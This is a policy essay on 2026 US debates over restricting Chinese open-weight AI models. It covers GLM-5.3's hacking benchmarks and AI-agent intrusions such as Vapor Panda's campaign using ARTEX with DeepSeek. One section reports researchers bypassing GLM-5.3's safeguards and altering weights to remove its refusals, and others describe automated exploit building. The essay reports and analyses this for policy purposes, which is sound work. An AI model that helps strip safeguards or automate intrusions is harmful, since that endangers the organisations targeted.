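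Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted in July that the government would rely on nonbinding warnings. He expected agencies to issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). One example, which The Decoder reports, was a Federal Reserve warning about possible backdoors in Chinese AI. He explains in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* that the aim would be to create enough risk to make every regulated company back off, but not so much that the largest cloud companies stop offering the models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

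It is disputed whether Ball was forecasting or recommending. The Stack's *Concerns grow that the US might actually "ban" open AI* treated his remark as advice, and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called the weaponisation of regulatory uncertainty "completely unacceptable." Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that deterrence by warning is protectionism without the evidence of underpricing and injury that a formal trade case would require. The remark had some support as a forecast, because an anonymous source had told Axios that the real campaign was "slower and more durable" than a ban and worked through procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure.

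Each of these measures could at most have removed some of the American hosts from which an intruder like the one who broke into the Korean banks could rent a model.

### Emergency powers and "informational materials"

The sanctions that Bessent threatened rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block dealings with foreign companies after declaring an emergency. Under an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, the president may not use the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials", whatever their format or means of transmission. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds.

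In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. They applied it to the videos and messages people exchanged through the app, but did not settle whether software itself is informational material.

No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify for the exemption. One argument that they do is that the statute's list of examples is open-ended and weights are files that developers publish openly, often for free. But all the listed examples are things that people read, watch or hear, whereas weights are numbers that make a computer do something, so a judge could reasonably see them as closer to a machine part than to a film. The Treasury has also long read the exemption narrowly, excluding material that is not yet finished when the parties make their deal. On that reading, a ban on paying Moonshot for hosted access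 or future versions would be much easier to defend than a ban on downloading K3 from a public website.

The limit matters beyond sanctions because the Commerce Department's supply-chain programme uses the same emergency powers. A company could therefore raise the same objection to a rule against Chinese weights. The limit does not affect the Entity List, which rests on a separate export-control statute, or what the government chooses to buy. Congress could also pass a new law, as it did in 2024 when it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld that law, but the constitutional protection of published code might still be an obstacle to a similar law on weights.

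### The letters of July 2026

The companies that use Chinese models organised first. On 22 July nearly 200 startups and investors, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to Trump and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, through a new group, the Little Tech Association. According to The Next Web, they warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that they also asked for world-leading American open models.

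The letter cited a survey of founders in the association's network, in which nearly half said open-weight models powered their products. An article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, repeats the result without giving the exact question or the number of respondents. The survey measures the use of open-weight models among founders, who have a stake in the outcome, so it gives little idea of what American voters think of open release or of Chinese models.

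Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the industry letter against restrictions. The letter had 25 signatories at launch, Fortune (2026) reports, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft. It calls for more computing power for startups and public investment in shared training data. It defends distillation as a normal technique but says targeted legal and commercial frameworks should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

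Just Security notes that the letter never mentions China. This probably helped attract signatures, because a company could oppose limits on open weights in general and still favour limits on Chinese models. OpenAI signed the letter and also told Axios that the United States needed a national framework to evaluate new models and manage their risks (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). It did not say what the framework would require of open models.

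JP Schnapper-Casteras, who wrote the Atlantic Council's article, criticizes country-based bans more directly. He asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He argues that regulators should pursue "conduct, not code" by enforcing the law against fraudulent accounts and stolen trade secrets, restricting access to advanced chips, and letting the government refuse to buy products it distrusts. This approach suits a dispute over distillation, where the accused companies are identifiable and have assets, but it would work less well against an anonymous attacker abroad, whom American prosecutors could not easily reach.

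Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, asked Lutnick in a letter of 29 July for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. He was most worried about Cursor, because large defence contractors write military software with its tools. He wrote that a ban would also send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives." The Commerce Department did not comment when Semafor reported on the letter.

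Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the founders' survey, in which only about half used open-weight models of any origin, though the two figures may describe different groups.

Anthropic did not join the industry letter and published its own position. In it, Amodei says his main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. His second concern is misuse by attackers. He argues that the first danger is the same whether or not the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. Besides mandatory testing, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation.

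The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic privately pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but he did not say whether his colleagues had.

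The reports and the denials may both be accurate. Anthropic openly asks for sanctions on distillation and tighter chip controls, which would restrict Chinese rivals but would not ban open weights. Sanctions on Moonshot could still affect K3's American users in much the same way as a ban.

Both companies stood to gain. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on their prices while they prepared to go public. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion. Their opponents had money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out. The startups wanted to keep a cheap supplier. Even Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Christopher Padilla,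 a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

### Four motives for restriction

Security, intellectual property, dependence and competition all appear in the case for restricting Chinese models, and each supports a different measure.

The security argument combines two dangers. One is that a Chinese model harms its users. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a request touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Procurement bans and restrictions on use are a reasonable response to that danger. The other is that attackers use the model against other people, which restrictions on American users do almost nothing to prevent.

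Complaints about intellectual property justify penalties for the company that copied, whether or not it publishes its weights. They also depend on evidence of copying, and Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

Cotton's chief concern is that American companies will come to depend on a supplier under Beijing's influence, and that the rest of the world will build on Chinese technology. Businesses choose these models because they are cheap and adaptable, so a ban without a comparable American substitute would raise their costs. For that reason, he also wants the government to support American open models.

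Officials rarely cite protection from competition as a reason for the measures, but most of them would probably have that effect. Truth on the Market identifies a problem with a formal complaint that China is dumping cheap models. Predatory pricing is profitable only if the seller can raise prices later, and a developer can hardly do that with weights it has given away.

A disaster caused with a Chinese model would mainly strengthen the fear of attackers, which is the concern these measures do least to address. Officials might still turn to them, as we would expect from Kingdon's account, because the measures are already drafted and voters may not distinguish between banning a model and stopping the people who misuse it.

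### The retreat, and a bill to promote American models

The administration had backed away from measures against Chinese developers before the October attacks. The New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had spent weeks debating the options with Bessent and Lutnick. The options ranged from sanctions and a trade blacklist to a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September, so diplomacy as well as lobbying may have influenced the decision.

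In early August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies may submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Chinese models remained a separate, unsettled question.

Some senators thought the government's treatment of American companies was making the problem worse. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff's office published in August, criticised the June order that led Anthropic to disable its models. It argued that such unpredictable intervention gives businesses more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. A customer who has downloaded a model's weights does not have to worry that a government order will switch the model off.

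Policy specialists also proposed a middle course of testing models before restricting any. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government publish its test results and set standards for models of any origin. The testing centre would cost about $60 million a year. The article's author, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held back the results for months. Another Just Security article proposes allowing Chinese models into the American market once they pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. How open the market stayed would depend on the standard. If it included political bias and resistance to manipulation, as *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests, no current Chinese model would come close to passing, by its author's estimate.

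By early September Congress was advancing a bill to encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This is close to what Cotton had asked for and Ball had predicted. The bill would leave American developers free to publish weights and American companies free to download Chinese models.

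## The release of GLM-5.3 and the dispute over how much danger it added

While Congress was advancing that bill, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at hacking. Zhipu AI, which goes by Z.ai outside China, had announced it on 14 August 2026. No disaster had happened, and in the United States the model's alarming capability was apparently not enough by itself to produce a release restriction. The government tested the model and published its findings, but no rule against publishing weights seems to have followed by the end of October. China drafted its export limit that month, after attackers had used Chinese models against banks.

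Z.ai restricted the release for only two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then published the weights under the MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, and have set no date for lifting that requirement.

Z.ai wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, by letting it practise on cyber tasks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says that the company did not train it as a dedicated cybersecurity model. Both accounts may be true if the cyber tasks were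 a small part of its training. The source of the skill matters for regulation because a developer can leave such tasks out of training, but if the skill comes with better programming anyway, a limit on hacking ability would also apply to most strong programming models.

Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them.

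### How capable the testers found it

Four organisations published results, and each had some stake in what they showed. Z.ai was promoting its own product. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by Anthropic, which sells a closed rival. Since April, Anthropic had also limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview because of that model's hacking ability, a decision that looks wiser the more dangerous GLM-5.3 is. Irregular, an AI security company, benefits from alarm about AI attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. When CAISI reported on DeepSeek in 2025, the department's secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

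The figures below for Z.ai's tests come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* and from KrASIA. Those for Anthropic's and CAISI's tests come from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and those for Irregular's tests come from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

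| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5 percent | Mythos 5: 83.8 percent |
| Z.ai | Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4 percent | Mythos 5: 78.0 percent; GLM-5.2: 24.4 percent |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Full takeover of a program (internal benchmark) | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
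| Irregular | Attacks in several stages | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |
| CAISI | Aggregate of cyber benchmarks | | About four months behind the US frontier |

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw, and it is much harder to produce than a report of the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Mythos Preview worried Anthropic most because it could turn a flaw into a complete attack.

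The two ExploitBench results, 54 percent and 12 percent, probably differ because they measure different things. CAISI describes the benchmark as a series of milestones towards an exploit. Z.ai's score seems to include credit for reaching some of those milestones, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits against the part of Google Chrome that runs websites' code.

The gap between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance. But Mythos Preview was by then more than four months old, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was far behind the newer Mythos 5 at building exploits. Z.ai also acknowledged that the model was better at finding flaws than at carrying out complete operations, and it had little reason to invent such a weakness.

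Irregular's scenarios are closer to a real intrusion because the model has to complete several dependent steps across a simulated network. GLM-5.3 finished three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3-Codex had finished none in an earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. However, a model that fails most of its attempts at a scenario can still count as having finished it at least once.

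Memory may also have inflated some scores. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in a separate test of finding flaws in public code, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that relies on memory should do worse on a company's private software. But the model cannot have relied on memory alone, because in one of Anthropic's sessions it found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit within a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention.

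The evidence on safeguards is more one-sided. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They also altered a copy of the model to weaken its refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the altered copy refused only about 3 and 2 percent, down from above 90 percent, while its general scientific ability stayed much the same. The same methods failed against Claude, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran that comparison.

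### What attackers could have used instead

A high score does not establish how much danger the release added. The marginal risk depends on what attackers would have used without GLM-5.3.

The attackers could have used an older open-weight model. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent on ExploitBench in July, so GLM-5.3 was a large step up if different testers' scores are comparable. In the same month Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the code-security company Semgrep, said that "nothing open-weight" came close to Mythos at generating exploits. He also said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that in his own tests, the software around a model mattered more than the choice of model. A capable attacker could therefore have closed part of the gap with a better agent framework.

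Attackers could also use closed models. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Criminals had also found ways past safeguards. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions with models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceX. But an attacker using a closed model, unlike one using GLM-5.3, may lose access to it partway through an attack.

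CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag is a misleading measure of this difference because its comparison included some American systems that only vetted users could get, which excluded most criminals. The more useful comparison is with the models those criminals could get, and among those, an unrestricted GLM-5.3 may have been the strongest tool for building exploits.

GLM-5.3 probably added least to the abilities of intelligence agencies, which already employ people who write exploits, and most to those of attackers with some skill and little money. Anthropic gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, and the model built a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40. The researcher who spent 20 minutes on the task was a specialist who knew what to ask for and could recognise success, so the experiment shows that the model can help experts do more, but it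 is much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

Any estimate of the danger GLM-5.3 added has to subtract its benefit to defenders. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects. But finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until they are fixed, and fixes were already far behind. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's June count, which showed that open-source projects had fixed 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities the company had reported to them.

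Even a large marginal risk might be temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. If one of them would have published its model's weights anyway, forbidding Z.ai to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 would have given defenders only some extra months. The benefit of that delay depends on how many repairs they complete in that time.

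### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, made the strongest case that people had exaggerated the danger. In early October he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that attacks would have increased, but only by speeding up existing trends. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached Mythos's level. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

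In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) later listed the warnings he had in mind. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos because attackers would have new flaws to use in essentially all software, a warning Lambert considers more reasonable than the other two.

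Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws than earlier models, so those warnings weren't simply hype. The dispute is about how much harm follows from such an ability.

The release of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence of what a leak of Mythos in April would have done, because defenders had more than four months to prepare for GLM-5.3. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An attacker with the same model in April could have targeted that software before anyone had looked for those flaws. A quiet September would therefore also be expected if holding Mythos back had worked. How much it helped is uncertain, because so many of the reported flaws remained unfixed.

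A month without news also doesn't mean much. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* mentions that attackers tampered with a backup program's update servers between April and July, but the attack wasn't widely discussed until October. Because the intruder in the South Korean banks had left his files exposed, investigators learned that he had used GLM-5.3.

A run of serious flaws and breaches followed in October, which security specialists called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that he was no expert on cybersecurity. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for what he called a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still held that there would be no disaster, by which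 he had meant public infrastructure going down. He said that this was not happening, although technology companies were working extra hard.

This makes his position more defensible and harder to refute. He had accused his opponents of making a prediction that events could prove wrong, but neither side had said how many attacks, or what kind, would settle the question.

Lambert cites an experiment by Epoch AI on the patch gap, the time between the discovery of a flaw and users installing the fix. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws and combine them into an attack. The model produced a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, so an exploit is only one step towards harm.

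Because of the patch gap, a model that is months behind the frontier is more useful to attackers than its rank suggests. It does not have to find a flaw itself if better models have already exposed it and many users have not updated. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn a published repair into an exploit in half an hour, a job that used to take specialists days. He was also the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw in an online shop. Developers have traditionally had up to 90 days to repair a flaw in private, on the assumption that nobody else would find it soon. Anand thinks that assumption no longer holds.

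### Which models were behind Black October

The best-known event of Black October was the discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that two groups found them. The security company Calif used OpenAI's models, and Google's subsidiary Wiz used Google's own. All of these models were closed, and both groups were trying to get the flaws fixed.

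That month, Microsoft issued its largest software update, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws. Claude, a closed model, had apparently helped find many of them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. The same newsletter mentions an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. People suspected that AI was involved, but nobody had confirmed it.

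Much of the alarm came from counts of disclosed flaws rather than attacks. Mother Jones reports that some of the largest technology providers and open-source projects together used to disclose a couple of dozen critical vulnerabilities a month and now disclose about 600. The Daily Dot cautions that disclosing a flaw does not mean anyone has exploited it. The rise may even be good news if defenders are finding old flaws before attackers do.

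Real attacks followed the PHP announcement, however. Details of the flaws had leaked before the repair was ready, and the repair did not at first cover older versions. The internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to use the flaws. Some of the attackers may well have used GLM-5.3, but nobody has published evidence that they did, and a website's incoming traffic does not usually show which model wrote an attack. The clearest link between October's attacks and open-weight models is the use of ARTEX with DeepSeek, but investigators have not shown that the attackers needed downloaded weights.

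The evidence links the most prominent discoveries to closed models, and the attacks to a mix of open and closed ones. This is a weak basis for a ban on models like GLM-5.3. To justify one, a government would have to show that attackers would have done less harm without public weights, and that this reduction in harm outweighs what defenders would lose. A rule from an American agency would be especially vulnerable, because a court can strike it down if the agency's evidence does not support it.

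Congress does not need that kind of proof to pass a law. Hawley's bill predates these attacks, and a legislator who already wanted a ban could cite Black October as a whole without saying which model did what. The uncertainty may even help such a legislator, since opponents cannot show that open-weight models played no part. The experts Mother Jones interviewed in August were mostly afraid of open-weight models, so blaming those models was an available explanation before the attacks.

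The first official advice was nonetheless about defence. The National Security Agency urged website owners to install the PHP patch immediately or take their sites offline. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that governments might have to monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps repair other people's servers themselves. Anthropic, which criticised GLM-5.3 the most, repeated its call for government testing and asked developers to put safeguards around models with advanced hacking ability.

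### The libraries that distribute weights

A government that did not want to ban publication could impose a duty on the libraries from which people download models, such as Hugging Face. A library can refuse or remove a file, but unlike a host, it cannot control a model in use.

Any restriction on the model would have to come quickly. The Italian technology company noze found in its *GLM-5.3* that outside developers had adapted the model within three days. By 2 September, one set of compressed versions had 74,544 downloads, and a set for the smaller Flash model had 27,387. Compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware and is unrelated to its safeguards. But Kumari reports that several developers also released versions with weakened safeguards within days of the launch.

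A library could keep the original and compressed versions and remove those that people had altered to stop the model from refusing. This would affect ordinary users little. Many of the altered versions are easy to find because their makers advertise the change. Those makers could respond by dropping the label or moving to another site, and anyone with the original can repeat the alteration, as Anthropic's researchers did. Removal would mainly hinder people who can run a model but cannot modify one.

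Restricting access would hinder some defenders. Hugging Face itself had relied on GLM-5.2 after its break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. A library could try giving altered versions only to security teams, but it would have to check each team, and one careless recipient could pass the file on.

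For GLM-5.3, removing the altered versions would have achieved little, because Anthropic got past the original's safeguards in most of its tests without changing the weights. A library that wanted to keep the model from attackers would have had to refuse to host the original before anyone downloaded it. Even then, Z.ai could have offered the weights on its own website.

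## American measures around the DeepSeek-driven attacks of October 2026

In October 2026, security companies reported that two Chinese hacking groups had used AI agents to attack hundreds of organisations, including American defence companies. Both groups used ARTEX, the agent framework used in the South Korean bank breaches, but investigators have linked only one of them, Vapor Panda, to a DeepSeek model. By the end of November, the federal government had published an order removing DeepSeek from its own systems and was discussing a further measure against Chinese models in general. The chairmen of two House committees had also sent it twelve recommendations. Most of this work had begun before the attacks.

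### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computer systems. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Thousands of customers share the product and give it access to their accounts, so anyone who controlled its credentials could enter those accounts too, as the security company Huntress explained in Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026).

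ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and discovered two days later that an intruder had gained this kind of access. The company took Cloud Backup and several other services offline, and was only starting to restore them on 22 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). By then, Microsoft had attributed the attack to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group had been using ARTEX since September.

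In a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), Microsoft wrote that the hackers had used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants", meaning customers' separate cloud environments. Infobae's headline overstates this as breaches of more than 2,250 companies. Microsoft did not publish the number of successful break-ins, but said that most of the group's targeting had failed and that a successful login did not necessarily mean the intruder had seen or taken any data. Huntress identified activity involving nearly 1,000 corporate accounts and confirmed unauthorised access to 162 of them.

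IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that, a few days earlier, the group's servers had made more than 151,000 attempts to log in to accounts at eight organisations, and that Microsoft saw none of them succeed. The group then got in with the stolen credentials. Automation left defenders very little time to react, since in several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in less than three hours.

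Nobody has publicly identified the model that Storm-0940 used. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX does not tie its users to a single provider. DeepSeek is a reasonable guess, because it was the main model in the Korean breaches and in Vapor Panda's campaign. But the ConnectWise attack could equally have run on a closed American model, so it is not evidence for or against restricting open weights.

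### Vapor Panda's espionage campaign

The evidence about models is better in the case of Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to China. It started using ARTEX on 17 October, and over the next 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single ARTEX controller. Its targets included foreign ministries on several continents and telecoms companies. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) also lists 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors as targets.

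CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of its targets. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this number combines confirmed cases with others in which CrowdStrike had moderate confidence of a successful intrusion. CrowdStrike confirmed post-intrusion activity at only nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor.

| | Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | Vapor Panda |
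|---|---|---|
| Targeted | More than 2,250 customer environments | More than 200 organisations |
| Confirmed or probably compromised | No published total | About 140 organisations |
| Confirmed | 162 accounts, by Huntress's count | Nine organisations |

Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek but also used another commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that a person typing commands usually manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

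The agents' planning in one intrusion consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. That would be expensive on many commercial services, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have saved money by running models on its own computers. If it did, DeepSeek's public weights mattered in this intrusion, which nobody has established in the case of the Korean banks. But the report's point is about cost, and CrowdStrike has not published proof that the group had its own copy. A group with ties to the Chinese state might also have obtained a Chinese model whose weights were not public.

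Vapor Panda was also experienced. CrowdStrike has tracked it since 2021, and some of what it needed for these attacks came from earlier thefts. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 containing keys that the body had probably never replaced. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* later connected this attack with a breach at the Greek foreign ministry, which the head of the country's cybersecurity authority had blamed on a known Chinese group. CrowdStrike did not name the Greek victim. Replacing the keys would probably have stopped that attack whichever model the agent used, which favours imposing duties on defenders over restricting releases.

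ARTEX helped the group attack many more organisations at once. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks with AI agents in September and 126 in October, up to the 29th, when it published its report. Part of that increase may be because investigators had learned in early October what traces to look for.

### The order of events

American officials published measures against Chinese AI in the same weeks as these attacks, but the dates mostly rule out a causal link between the two.

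| Date in 2026 | Attacks and findings about them | Government acts and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | | Two House committees open an investigation into Chinese models |
| 24 July | | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signs its order against DeepSeek but does not publish it |
| Late August | Google's researchers start to see ARTEX in break-ins | |
| September | Storm-0940 starts using ARTEX | |
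| 8 September | | Three security agencies issue an advisory on Chinese developers |
| Late September to early October | An intruder breaches South Korean banks and lenders | |
| 15–17 October | ConnectWise discovers its intruder | |
| 17 October | Vapor Panda starts using ARTEX | |
| 19 October | | DHS makes its order public |
| 21 October | Microsoft names Storm-0940 | |
| 29 October | CrowdStrike reports on Vapor Panda | |
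| 18 November | | Reuters reports a plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models |
| 20 November | | The House committees publish their report |

### The September advisory

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, issued the advisory of 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of copying the abilities of American models by distillation, probably with Beijing's knowledge. Storm-0940 may already have been using ARTEX by then, but the advisory was about a different problem.

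Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, and date the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models, or they may have got the dates wrong.

The advisory's three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with each other. Following this advice might slow the development of the next Chinese model, but it would not stop attackers from using the current ones. The advisory is not binding, though the House committees later cited it among their evidence.

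### The order against DeepSeek

DHS went further and ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed the order on 24 July and that it took effect that day. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. Both dates precede the Korean breaches and both of the Chinese groups' campaigns, so neither those attacks nor CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda can have prompted the order. They might have influenced the decision to publish it in October, but press accounts do not explain the delay of almost three months.

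The legal basis for excluding DeepSeek is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from its technology purchases. An inter-agency council reviewed DeepSeek and recommended the exclusion, which Mullin then imposed on civilian agencies. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for the systems they oversee. Their orders give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

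The reasons Mullin and DHS gave all concern the government's own use of DeepSeek, not attackers' use of it against other people. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts, and what federal employees type into its applications could reach servers in China, where the state has broad powers to demand data. Mullin also warned that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses, and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. DHS added the risk of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers.

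Most of these reasons apply to hosted access or to the app, but the order also requires civilian agencies to remove other companies' products developed "using DeepSeek implementations". This wording could plausibly cover an American company's product that runs a modified DeepSeek model on American servers, even if the product sends no data to China. The main reason to remove such a product is the fear that the model has hidden weaknesses.

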